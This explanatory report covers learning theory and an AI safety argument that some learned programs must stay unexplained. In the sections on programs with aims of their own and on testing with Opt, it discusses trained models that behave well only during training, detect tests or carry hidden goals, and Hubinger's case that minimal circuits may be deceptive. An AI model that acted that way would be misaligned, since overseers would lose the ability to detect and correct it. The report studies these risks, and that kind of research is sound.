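# Brute-force search in learning and the limits of explaining what AI systems learn

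## Learning as a search through programs

Machine learning is a way to get a computer program without writing it. People choose a large set of possible programs, collect examples of a task, and have a computer search the set for a program that scores well on the examples. Image classifiers and chatbots are made with versions of this procedure. The search can take a great deal of computation, and it often finds a program that works in tests, though nobody can say why. Computational learning theory, which dates from the 1980s, studies how much computation the search needs. The lack of explanation has become a concern in AI safety, where one argument is that some of what a capable system learns must stay unexplained.

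Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, counted a program as learned if a machine acquires it by any means other than explicit programming. He also had in mind human skills such as recognising a table at sight, where "we find it difficult to articulate what algorithm we are really using". Cotra, in *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, gives the example of tic-tac-toe. A weak player could list every possible strategy, play them all against one another and keep the one that wins most often. The player would then have a strong program but understand the game no better than before.

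That procedure is brute-force search, which tries candidates one after another and tests each, without using structure that would rule out many at once. In this field, a learner is any procedure that takes examples and returns a program meant to predict new ones, whether or not it has a mind or a goal.

### Three bits, 256 functions

In *Is Learning Feasible?*, a lecture at Purdue University, Chan (2020) works through a small case. Each input is a string of three bits, so there are 2^3 = 8 possible inputs. A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to each input, which makes 2^8 = 256 possible functions. A brute-force learner lists all 256 and removes every function that gives the wrong output for an example. Each new example halves the list, so Chan's six examples leave four candidates.

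| Input | Label | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | ? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | ? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Candidate 2 outputs 1 when exactly one bit is 1. Candidate 4 outputs 1 when the number of ones is odd. Both rules are natural and fit the data perfectly, but they give different outputs for 111. On each unseen input, two of the four remaining candidates output 0 and two output 1, so the learner can only guess even after searching every candidate.

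A smaller set of candidates helps. Suppose the learner knows in advance that the target is a parity function, which computes whether the number of ones among a chosen set of input bits is odd. There are only eight parity functions on three bits, one for each choice of set, and the examples 001, 010 and 100 are enough to identify candidate 4.

There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n input bits, which comes to 65,536 functions for four bits and about 4.3 billion for five. A computer that tested a billion functions a second would test all the five-bit functions in a little over four seconds, but it would need about 585 years for six bits.

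### Circuits and running time

Hardly any of these functions has a short program, so learning theorists usually restrict attention to the ones that do. Their standard measure of length is the circuit, a fixed network of simple logic gates (AND, OR and NOT), and the size of a circuit is its number of gates. Rao (2023), in *Communication complexity and Circuits*, points out that a circuit is also a program in a very plain language, with one assignment per line. Here is one for candidate 4, with inputs x1, x2 and x3:

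1. y1 = x1 OR x2
2. y2 = x1 AND x2
3. y3 = NOT y2
4. y4 = y1 AND y3
5. y5 = y4 OR x3
6. y6 = y4 AND x3
7. y7 = NOT y6
8. y8 = y5 AND y7

The first four lines compute whether x1 and x2 differ, and the last four compute whether that result differs from x3. Each additional input bit requires four more gates, so computing the parity of 100 bits takes only 396.

Very few functions can be computed by small circuits. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, show that once n reaches 100, almost all functions on n bits require circuits of size at least 2^n/(10n), which is about 10^27 for 100 bits. They prove this by counting circuits. At most s^(3s) circuits have size s (they include the inputs in the size), and for moderate s that is far below 2^(2^n), the number of functions on n bits. The number of possible circuits can still be large, up to 10^9000 by this bound for circuits of size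 1,000.

A procedure is efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows as a fixed power of the problem size n, such as n^3. It takes exponential time if that time grows like 2^n. At n = 100, n^3 is a million and 2^n is about 10^30. Doubling n multiplies n^3 by eight and squares 2^n.

### Probably approximately correct learning

A learner that sees only some of the inputs cannot guarantee a perfect answer. The "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model, introduced in Valiant's paper, is the usual way to state what it can guarantee. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the modern form. An unknown target function f belongs to a class C that the learner knows, for instance all circuits up to a certain size. The learner receives random inputs x from an unknown distribution D, each with its correct label f(x). It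 returns a program h, whose error is the probability that h and f disagree on a fresh input from D. For every f in C and every D, a PAC learner for C must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a program whose error is at most ε.

The error ε allows for inputs so rare that the sample may never contain them, and the failure probability δ allows for the chance that the sample is very unrepresentative. The program h must also run quickly, since otherwise a learner could leave all the computation until it had to make a prediction. The guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution D as the sample. Servedio's example is an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

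The number of examples follows from a short calculation. A candidate with error above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the learner chooses from a set H of |H| candidates, the chance that any such bad candidate survives all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). That chance is no more than δ when

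m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

The number of examples needed depends on the size of the set only through its logarithm. For the 10^9000 circuits in Arora and Barak's count, with ε and δ both at 0.01, the formula gives about 2.1 million examples, a modest dataset by current standards. With 99% probability, any circuit of size 1,000 that fits all of them is right on at least 99% of new inputs. But finding such a circuit by brute force means searching through up to 10^9000 candidates.

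Some classes have structure that lets the learner avoid listing every candidate. Servedio's first example is the class of conjunctions, rules such as "x1 is 1 and x4 is 0". On 100 bits there are 3^100 of them, about 5 × 10^47. The learner starts with the 200 possible conditions ("x1 is 1", "x1 is 0", and so on) and deletes every condition that an example labelled 1 violates. The remaining conditions form a rule that fits the data. The textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* presents the same idea as a search from the most specific rule towards more general ones, in which each step rules out many candidates that the learner never writes down.

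### Proper and improper learning

A proper learner must return a program from the class C, while an improper learner may return any program that runs fast enough and predicts well. This difference can determine whether efficient learning is possible.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains the standard example. It concerns rules that join three conjunctions with OR, so the output is 1 if at least one of the three holds. Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved that no efficient learner can always return a rule of this form, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. But an efficient improper learner exists, because any such rule is equivalent to a long list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause is an OR of three conditions, one from each conjunction. The learner starts with every possible three-condition clause and deletes each one that fails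 on an example with label 1. The clauses of the true rule never fail on such an example, so they survive, and they are enough to reject every example with label 0.

Learning lists of clauses requires more data. On 100 bits there are up to 8 million clauses, and with ε and δ again at 0.01, the sample formula gives about 550 million examples for lists of clauses, compared with about 33,000 for the original rules. These are upper bounds, and cruder than a careful analysis would give, but they illustrate the tradeoff Zhao describes, in which the learner avoids a computational barrier by using more data. The resulting predictor is accurate but may be huge, and the learner never finds the three-part rule behind the labels.

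A proof that proper learning is hard therefore does little to show that prediction is hard. Hardness for improper learners is a much stronger result, because it rules out every efficient algorithm for finding a good predictor.

### Gradient descent as local search

Today's AI systems are neural networks. A network computes weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over many layers. The architecture is fixed and the weights are adjustable numbers, so every setting of the weights is a different candidate program.

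Training usually works by local search. In the simplest kind, which Cotra describes, the learner starts from random weights, tries a number of small random changes, keeps the best and repeats. Gradient descent replaces the random trials with a calculation. For each weight it computes a slope: how much the network's error on the current examples would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. The learner then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error,

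new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η is the step size, and computes the slopes again.

Backpropagation calculates the slopes for all the weights by working backwards through the network's computation. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, explains that this gives the entire gradient using a constant multiple of the computation needed for a single evaluation. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that this multiple is often four to five and that the method needs some extra memory. Measuring the slopes by nudging one weight at a time would take one run of the network per weight, plus one more. For a network with a billion weights, each step with backpropagation therefore takes about as much computation as five runs instead of a billion.

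Blind search does far worse. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates that random weights have a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of reproducing a trained language model, Pythia 31M, which is tiny by current standards. That figure probably overstates the difficulty of finding some good model by luck, since it covers only networks that behave almost exactly like this one and the method tends to underestimate the probability, but random guessing would be hopeless even after a very large correction.

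Local search can also work without gradients. Evolution strategies are a family of methods that try many random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that score well. Cotra judged that random trials would take too much computation for networks with billions of weights, but *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) presents a version designed for networks of that size, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) cites results in which such methods compete with reinforcement learning at fine-tuning language models. Fine-tuning starts from a network that already works, which makes the search easier. Both gradient descent and evolution strategies use differences in score between nearby programs to choose a direction, so neither has a direction to follow if every small change leaves the score the same.

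### Data, computation and explanation

Discussions of what machines can learn often run together three questions that have separate answers.

There is usually enough data to learn small circuits. Servedio notes that a number of examples polynomial in n is enough even for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, provided the learner can search by brute force.

Even if two million examples are enough to determine a good circuit, finding it may take an impractical amount of computation. Hardness theorems, most of which rely on assumptions from cryptography, show that no efficient learner, proper or improper, can learn certain classes of small circuits.

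An explanation here means an account of how a program works from which its behaviour can be derived without sampling its outputs. It need not be readable by people. The parity circuit has such an explanation. Each block of four gates computes whether its two inputs differ, so a chain of 99 blocks computes whether the number of ones among 100 bits is odd. This argument covers all 2^100 inputs, far more than anyone could test. A program is opaque if tests show that it works but no such explanation is available.

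The PAC guarantee does not help explain how a learned program works. Its derivation depends only on the number of candidate programs and their agreement with the examples, so it applies equally to opaque and transparent programs. Even with unlimited data and computing power, a learner could therefore return an excellent predictor that nobody understands.

When does a learner have no faster way to find a good program than trying the candidates one by one? Can anyone explain a program found this way, or only test it?

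## The argument that some learned reasoning must stay unexplained

Some researchers in AI safety worry that both answers could be bad at once. If people can get certain useful programs only by search, and nobody can explain those programs afterwards, then a developer who insists on understanding every part of an AI system has to leave them out. Other developers will not. The argument has four premises:

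1. People can find some valuable programs only by search.
2. A program found that way may have no explanation that anyone can obtain at a comparable cost.
3. Assurance about an AI system requires explaining each part it has learned.
4. A developer who does without such programs falls behind.

The conclusion is that a developer must give up either capability or full explanation.

The numbered premises are this report's reconstruction from scattered, mostly informal writings of 2018 to 2020. Many of these writings are by Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI. AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Christiano did not consider the conclusion settled, and much of his work was an attempt to avoid it.

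Premise 2 needs support separate from premise 1, though the two are easy to confuse. A search is irreducible if no method does substantially better than trying candidates. Premise 1 is most secure for these searches, because a faster method would have to exploit some structure in the problem, and that structure might also explain why the resulting program works. But an irreducible search can still leave nothing unexplained. Opening a safe may take a million tries, but there is no mystery afterwards about why the right combination works.

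### Keeping a program because it works

Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, describes the kind of program at issue with a procedure of three steps:

- Start with a training set of images and their labels.
- Search over simple programs for one that predicts the labels well.
- Run that program on a new image to predict its label.

He asks whether an overseer made up of many people could be at least as well informed as this procedure, a property he calls ascription universality. Two proposed safety schemes seem to depend on the answer. In amplification, an overseer judges hard tasks by splitting them into easier ones for copies of the current model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

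The program's record on old images is a good reason to believe its label for a new one, and also a reason to take seriously what it computes on the way to that label. A simple classifier might detect a curve typical of dog pictures, while a sophisticated one might carry out long deductions about the scene. An overseer who sees only the label misses these computations, some of which may matter.

How hard it is to catch up depends on what the search returns. Suppose it returns a program that makes short deductions from a list of axioms, such as the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The overseer can follow the deductions and check that the axioms account for the past data. By Bayes' rule,

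P(axioms | data) ∝ P(data | axioms) × P(axioms),

so axioms that make the data likely become more credible themselves. The overseer can then use them to draw every conclusion that the program draws.

A physical simulation is harder. A program might predict what happens in a room by tracking every atom in it. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation determines a great deal about them, but none of its variables represents Alice. The overseer needs a translation from the positions of atoms to statements about people, which Christiano calls a "bridging" hypothesis, and finding one takes another search.

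### Alien reasoning

Christiano's most difficult example is a forecasting method that no person would naturally use. The question always has the same form, for instance whether the stock market will go up today. Let X(0) be the proposition that it will, and let X(1), X(2) and so on be other propositions, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false. The program fills in a matrix A, a square table of numbers. Its entry A(i, j) stands for the expected value of X(i)X(j), which is the probability that both propositions are true. Real probabilities would have to satisfy certain constraints, so the program imposes them on the table:

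- If the context implies that X(i) is true, then A(i, j) = A(j, j) for every j.
- If X(i) and X(j) together imply X(k), then A(i, j) ≤ A(i, k).
- The matrix is positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum aX(1) + bX(2) + … has a negative expected square.

Many matrices satisfy all the constraints. The program chooses the one with the largest log determinant, which is the logarithm of a single number computed from all the entries. It then outputs A(0, 0) as its probability that the market will go up.

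Small cases illustrate this. Suppose X(1) is certainly true and has no bearing on the market. If p is A(0, 0), the matrix has rows (p, p) and (p, 1), and its determinant is p − p². This is largest at p = 1/2, so the forecast is 50%, as it should be without evidence. Now add a proposition X(2) whose truth would guarantee a rise, and let q be its probability. The determinant becomes q(p − q)(1 − p), which is largest at q = 1/3 and p = 2/3. This also looks reasonable, since the market rises in two of the three possible combinations of X(0) and X(2). With a second such proposition, however, the method gives 3/4, while counting the possible combinations gives 4/5.

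So the method behaves sensibly, though it does not quite follow the obvious rule. A partial argument for it is that, for normally distributed quantities, a larger determinant means greater uncertainty, so the program chooses the matrix that adds the fewest assumptions beyond the constraints. The argument does not carry over exactly to propositions that are either true or false, because they are not normally distributed. Christiano remarks that if the scheme worked well, its success would be "largely an empirical fact".

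A user who got this program from a search would not have even the partial argument, only a large matrix with unlabelled rows and a forecast that kept turning out right. Christiano concludes that finding the argument that a program works is a separate problem from finding the program, and might be much harder. He adds that a version that people can follow may be much larger than the program itself, and he does not expect every good strategy to have a clean, understandable argument in its favour.

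These remarks are the main source for premise 2. They are expectations, and he does not give an example of a strategy that provably lacks an argument. He also suggests a way to manage without an argument. The overseer can learn from the record that the program predicts well, then look for an interpretation of the rows that explains both the constraints and the success. He hoped that this second search would not be much harder than the first. This is close to the general conjecture that explaining a program is about as hard as finding it.

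Even very small trained networks can be difficult to explain. *AlgZoo*, a collection from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains uninterpreted networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters. The family that ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. A programmer can write code for this task in a few lines, but it is hard to work out how the networks do it. This shows that people can train a network long before they can explain it. It does not establish the minimum work an explanation would take, since a better method might make these networks easy to explain. ARC now hopes to detect structure as training adds it, instead of recovering it all from the finished network.

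### Ramanujan's continued fraction

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (Zhu, 2019) discusses a similar case from human mathematics. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results and often could not say where they came from. In one story, he was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When asked how he did it, he said that he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem, that he asked himself which one, and that the answer came to his mind.

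The answer is easy to check. The two sums are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2, and n = 288, x = 204 makes both sides 41,616. The general solution comes from the continued fraction for √2, which gives successively better approximations. Every second one (3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on) has the form (2n + 1)/2x, and 577/408 gives the street with 288 houses. A student can verify all this in a few minutes without knowing how to see the answer at once.

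Zhu asks about HCH, an idealised tree of people who each answer a question by consulting further copies of the same arrangement. He considers a trained theorem prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. Zhu accepts that step-by-step verbal reasoning could verify its results, just as later mathematicians have proved nearly all of Ramanujan's, but he doubts that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. A reply to his post added that reverse engineering the prover might take far more resources than running it.

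The example supports premise 1 better than premise 3. We can be sure of a proven theorem without explaining the intuition that led Ramanujan to it. If he had used the same intuition to recommend an economic policy or a reactor design, there would be no proof to check, and his record in number theory would be weak evidence that the recommendation was sound.

### Search and design

*Search versus design* (Flint, 2020) gives the fullest case for premise 3. In design, engineers start from materials they understand and build upwards, dividing the work into parts. Each part comes with a simple, accurate story about it, so other people can use it without remembering the details. Search keeps whatever scores best and provides no such story. A car is designed, and a mechanic can take it apart into an engine, a transmission and other parts that each make sense separately. Biologists have been trying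 for centuries to work out trees, which evolution produced through search, and have not finished.

Flint's main example is a developer who has never heard of sorting algorithms and needs to sort lists of integers in a setting where one mistake would be fatal. The developer trains a neural network. Conditions are nearly ideal because a computer can generate unlimited examples with perfect labels, and the network passes every test. But any set of tests has a longest list and a largest integer, and nothing guarantees that the network works beyond them. The PAC guarantee does not extend to longer lists or larger integers, and it allows some errors even where it applies. Flint would not rely on the network without breaking it into parts and understanding each one. A short proof can show that a textbook sorting program works for lists of every length.

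Flint accepts that tests alone may be enough for simple things, and requires an account of how something works only for sophisticated artifacts such as aircraft. American regulators approve a new aircraft based on tests and the manufacturer's description of each subsystem. Premise 3 in its full form is stricter, because it requires an explanation for every learned part. A passenger may reasonably want somebody to understand the engine without wanting an explanation of every minor detail.

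Flint argues that search produces things people cannot decompose because the great majority of possible programs are tangled and ordinary training does nothing to favour the exceptions. Even if a network began in a well-organised state, most steps of gradient descent would probably lead away from it. This argument relies on the proportion of programs that are tangled, and it could fail if tidy programs also tended to score better or to be easier to reach. Flint also reports an opposing argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. A finite dataset cannot single out one best model, so many models will usually perform almost equally well, and there is a good chance that people can understand at least one of them. That would weaken premise 2 for the tasks where it holds, although someone would still have to find the understandable model.

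Another objection is that the contrast between design and search is too sharp, because real design involves a good deal of search. Engineers build prototypes, see what breaks and try again. Flint kept notes while writing a small program over about five hours, and was struck by how little the work resembled optimisation. It felt more like following known recipes. Yet when he met a misleading error code, he found the cause by trying the names of projects that did and did not exist. Earlier programmers presumably discovered some of the recipes by trial and error too. Learning also depends on design, since people designed the architecture and training algorithm of every neural network.

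The objection blurs the line between the two methods, but most of Flint's point still holds. After his experiments, Flint knew what the error code meant and could use that fact in the rest of the program. A training run, by contrast, ends with new weights and a better score. Flint proposes automating design so that computers produce artifacts together with accurate stories about them, efficiently enough to compete with search.

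### Programs with aims of their own

Careful testing might be enough for a program that is merely untidy, but a more serious worry is that a trained model may itself carry out a kind of optimisation, with a goal that differs from the one its developers used to select it. Filan (2021) discusses this possibility at length with Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. Such a model could make excellent predictions throughout training, because it would otherwise have been discarded, and then act differently once conditions changed. Its test results would look the same as those of a harmless model. An explanation of its workings could reveal the difference, which gives premise 3 much of its force.

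In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), Christiano asks whether a strict limit on size would rule out such programs, which he calls daemons. He suspects that the smallest circuit that solves a problem would not be one. If a circuit works out whether predicting well would serve its goal, and the answer during training is always yes, then a circuit with "yes" built in would do the same job with fewer gates, and it could never reach a different answer.

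Turning this into a proof is difficult. Nobody has an exact definition of a daemon. The goal-directed part of the circuit may also be thoroughly mixed with the part that does useful work, and in an extreme case cryptography could disguise the whole circuit, so that no efficient procedure could extract a smaller one. A proof would only need to show that a smaller circuit exists, but the natural way to show that is to describe how to build it.

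Hubinger (2019) argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that they may well be. He first explains why one might hope they are not. Training that favours short programs may well favour dangerous ones, because a few lines can describe a powerful optimiser with a simple goal, and most simple goals are not what the developers want. But an optimiser that behaves well only during training has to keep checking whether training is over. This takes computation, so a penalty on computation should count against such an optimiser.

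Hubinger's counterargument uses tasks that are themselves about learning, such as "classify this image according to this training data". A circuit could store the answers to a small number of these tasks. As the number grows, storing the answers requires too large a circuit, and the smallest circuit that handles all the tasks might instead run a learning algorithm, which finds a good policy for the task at hand and then follows it. The size limit applies to the circuit as a whole, so the learning algorithm inside need not select policies that are small in the same sense, and might instead select the simplest ones. Hubinger supposes that it finds a deceptive policy for at least one task. He then combines all the tasks into one large task and shows that the smallest circuit for the large task is deceptive too.

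Only the last step of the argument is a proof, and the rest is conditional. In the comments on the post, one reader doubted that the smallest circuit would ever need to learn. The reader argued that people train image classifiers because they do not know how to write the solution directly, but the smallest circuit could still contain that solution, or at least a set of very good heuristics. Hubinger replied that he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. Another reader pointed out that the proof does not depend on the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property. On that reading, Hubinger has shown that the questions about one task and about many tasks have the same answer, but he has not shown what it is.

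The smallest-circuit question therefore remains open. As Christiano acknowledged, it is also fairly removed from practice, because realistic training methods strongly favour simple programs, not only ones that need little computation. It matters to the argument because no one has proven that limiting a program's size and running time makes it safe to trust without looking inside it.

### The cost of doing without

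Premise 4 concerns what happens to a developer who refuses unexplained programs. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *How OpenAI is developing real solutions to the 'AI alignment problem'*, Christiano imagines an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that people cannot follow. They can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they do not understand it. If they always refuse, he says, they permanently rule out a large range of things the AI could do.

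A cautious developer might accept that loss, but others may not, and those who move faster gain a larger share of wealth and influence. Christiano called competitive pressure, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. He then qualified this, guessing that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without it, because people would still want better technology soon. Premise 4 is therefore partly a claim about institutions, and developers could weaken it without any technical discovery if they all agreed to wait.

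To study the technical part separately, Christiano's *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019) supposes that developers have a magic box called Opt. They give it any program U that assigns a score to each string of n bits, and it returns the string with the highest score:

Opt(U) = argmaxₓ U(x).

The box uses only n times as much computation as evaluating U once, while naive search would need 2^n evaluations. For n = 100, that is 100 evaluations compared with about 10^30. No known algorithm can do this for every U. The box is a simplified stand-in for very capable machine learning, since a string of bits can encode a program.

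Two calls to Opt are enough to build a crude but powerful AI system. The developer collects data from many sensors, including a reward channel. The first call finds a program M that predicts the data well. The second finds a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward when it interacts with M. The reward channel is the only part of this recipe that refers to what people want. Over a long enough period, such a policy may acquire influence to secure its reward.

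Christiano asks whether a developer could build an aligned system that is competitive with this one, meaning nearly as capable and computationally efficient. He would like the extra computation to become negligible in proportion as the models grow, and would accept a constant-factor increase at worst. The aligned system has to call Opt too. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explained in a comment that Opt is the only thing in this imagined world that can do an exponential search with little computation. A developer who avoided it would have to run the 10^30 evaluations or settle for a worse M and π.

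Calling Opt many times is also a problem when the rival calls it twice. Amplification normally involves a sequence of agents, each of which helps to oversee the next, and each agent could need a separate call. Christiano noted one exception, where each agent has twice as many bits as the one before. Counting back from the final call, the compute needed is then proportional to n, n/2, n/4 and so on, so the whole sequence takes less than twice the compute of the final call. He thought it more likely that a solution would avoid amplification altogether. His preferred idea was to find a second policy, only slightly more complicated than π, that answers questions using everything π has learned. He left open how to write a score that rewards such answers, and whether such a policy always exists.

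Opt would help a great deal with testing. Suppose a developer has a program B(π, x) that outputs 1 when policy π behaves badly on input x, and 0 otherwise. For a given policy, one call to Opt answers the question

is there an x with B(π, x) = 1?

and returns such an input if there is one. Finding a safe policy in the first place means answering a different question:

is there a π such that B(π, x) = 0 for every x?

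To give Opt this problem, the developer would need a U that scores each policy by its worst behaviour. Evaluating that U even once requires a search through all possible inputs. Opt could do that search easily, but U has to be an ordinary program, which cannot call Opt. A commenter called Buck pointed this out and added that the developer can still choose a policy by other means, search for an input on which it behaves badly, and refuse to run it if the search finds one. In the worst case, the result is a system that does nothing. The developer could also add each bad input to a list and look for a new policy that handles the whole list, but this might take an enormous number of rounds.

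This kind of test bears on premise 3. If Opt existed and B were reliable, a developer could use exhaustive search to be sure that a policy had no bad inputs, without understanding how the policy worked. The hard part would then be building B, which has to recognise bad behaviour in every situation, including cases where a policy acts well only because it detects the test. One commenter doubted that anyone could write such a program. Christiano replied that he did not expect people to write most of it by hand, and hoped to obtain it with Opt as well.

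He also posed an easier version of the problem, in which Opt takes the full 2^n evaluations and the unaligned rival is as slow as brute force. If nobody could safely match even that rival, he would be relatively pessimistic about aligning machine learning. An impossibility result for the version in which Opt takes little compute would worry him less. Real training proceeds by many small steps, so the current model can help to judge the next one without a new search each time, whereas Opt has no intermediate stages.

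## Small circuits that no efficient method can learn

Premise 1 is best supported in cases where every fast learner must fail, including learners nobody has invented yet. Cryptography provides such cases, because cryptographers try to build functions that are easy to compute but that outsiders cannot predict.

Alan Turing made an early attempt at a small program that nobody could learn from its replies. It ran on a computer in Manchester, took up only 1,000 units of storage, and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies "to be able to predict any replies to untried values", in a passage that the survey *Pseudorandom Functions* (Bogdanov and Rosen, 2017) quotes at its start. A short program that predicts every reply certainly exists, because Turing's own program does so, but he claimed that nobody could find it,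 or anything equivalent, from the replies alone.

### One-way and pseudorandom functions

A function f is one-way if a computer can calculate f(x) in polynomial time but no efficient algorithm can work backwards. More exactly, for every efficient algorithm A, which may make random choices, the probability

Pr[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)]

is negligible when x is a random string of n bits. Negligible means that it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c. The algorithm need not recover x itself, since any input with the same output counts as a success. The usual candidate is multiplication. A computer multiplies two large primes almost instantly, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer.

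A pseudorandom function is really a family of functions F_k, one for each value of a secret key k. Imagine a sealed box that returns an output for any input. It contains either F_k, with k chosen at random, or a truly random function R, whose every output comes from a separate coin toss. The family is pseudorandom if, for every efficient test T that can query the box on any inputs,

|Pr[T accepts F_k] − Pr[T accepts R]|

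is negligible. The two kinds of function could hardly be less alike in length. On 128-bit inputs, a full description of a random function takes 2^128 bits, while F_k needs only a key and a short program.

One-way functions are enough to build pseudorandom ones, as *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) recalls. An intricate first step turns a one-way function into a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from random bits. The second step, due to Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, is simple. Take a generator G that doubles the length of its seed, and call the two halves of its output G₀ and G₁. Start with the key as the seed and read the input one bit at a time. If the bit is 0, the next seed is the G₀ half, and if it is 1, the next seed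 is the G₁ half. For the input 101 this gives

F_k(101) = G₁(G₀(G₁(k))).

The possible paths form a tree with 2^n endpoints, but reaching any one of them takes only n uses of G, so the circuit is small. If a learning problem needs a one-bit label, the first bit of the final string can serve as one.

### From learning to code-breaking

Servedio credits Valiant with observing that no efficient learner can learn a pseudorandom function. The proof uses a learner to distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random one. Suppose L efficiently learns all polynomial-size circuits, and a tester has a black box g that computes either the pseudorandom function F_k or a random function.

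1. The tester runs L on random inputs x with labels g(x). If L asks for the label of an input of its own choosing, the tester gets it from the box.
2. L returns a program h.
3. The tester draws a fresh input and checks whether h and the box give the same label.
4. If they agree, the tester guesses that the box contains F_k, and otherwise that it contains a random function.

If the box contains F_k, the labels come from a small circuit, so L must succeed. With ε and δ both at 0.01, h matches the box with probability at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. If the box contains a random function R, the fresh label is a coin toss independent of every label L has seen, so h matches it half the time, except in the very unlikely case that the fresh input repeats an earlier one. The test therefore accepts F_k at least 98% of the time and R about 50% of the time, and it runs in polynomial time because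 L and h do. But no efficient test can distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random one, so if pseudorandom functions exist, there is no such L.

A much weaker learner would also break the function. If h were right on 51% of fresh inputs, the tester could compare h with the box on about 40,000 of them and distinguish 51% from 50% fairly reliably. The same holds for any advantage over chance that shrinks no faster than 1/n^c.

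The tester uses only the predictions of h, not its form, so the result applies to improper learners. It also applies to learners that design their own experiments, and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives a version of the proof with both random examples and chosen inputs. The argument does not depend on how L works or what it is for, so it covers gradient descent, a team of mathematicians and an AI system with its own aims. Information beyond the function's inputs and outputs could help, though. A learner that saw part of the key, or the intermediate seeds in the tree, would face a different problem.

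### A 128-bit key

Consider the family of all F_k with 128-bit keys. It has 2^128 members, so ln |H| is about 88.7. With ε = δ = 0.01, the standard bound on the number of examples gives

(88.7 + 4.6)/0.01 ≈ 9,300.

That is enough data to single out a good key, and a laptop could store it easily. But a learner that tries every key may need 2^128 trials, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At 10^18 trials a second, this would take about 10^13 years, hundreds of times the age of the universe.

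Cryptographers believe that the 128-bit-key version of AES, a widely used cipher, behaves much like this family, because decades of attacks on it have failed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a new attack, found with an AI model, on a weakened form of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling. The attack does not affect any system in use.

The theorem rules out only learners whose running time is polynomial in the length of the key. There may be a method that is far faster than trying every key but still impractical, so the theorem does not establish the figure of 10^13 years.

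The key's length also matters for premise 1. At the same speed, a computer would try all 40-bit keys in about a microsecond and find an excellent predictor. No one can find a 128-bit key this way, so no developer gains an advantage by being willing to search for it. The programs that could put a cautious developer at a disadvantage are those in between, for which a search is feasible but no method that needs much less computation works.

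### Simpler formulas

Over more than thirty years, researchers have proven similar hardness results for one class after another of circuits simpler than ciphers. They have nearly always needed assumptions from cryptography or about typical random problems. Researchers usually show that a task is hard by encoding a known hard problem in it, so that any answer to the task reveals the answer to the problem. Daniely and Vardi (2021) explain in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* that this is very difficult when the learner is improper, because it can return an answer in any form.

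Michael Kearns and Valiant found a way around this with public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. In the general method Zhao describes, an attacker encrypts random messages to produce as many coded messages as needed, each labelled with its correct decryption. A learner trained successfully on these pairs would decrypt new messages. So if the encryption is secure, any class that contains the decryption function must be hard to learn.

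Kearns and Valiant applied this to the RSA cryptosystem and to related problems, including factoring. They showed that Boolean formulas and finite automata are hard to learn. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate. An automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. The labels contain no noise, but the inputs are coded messages, so the result does not cover learners that only need to handle a more ordinary distribution of inputs.

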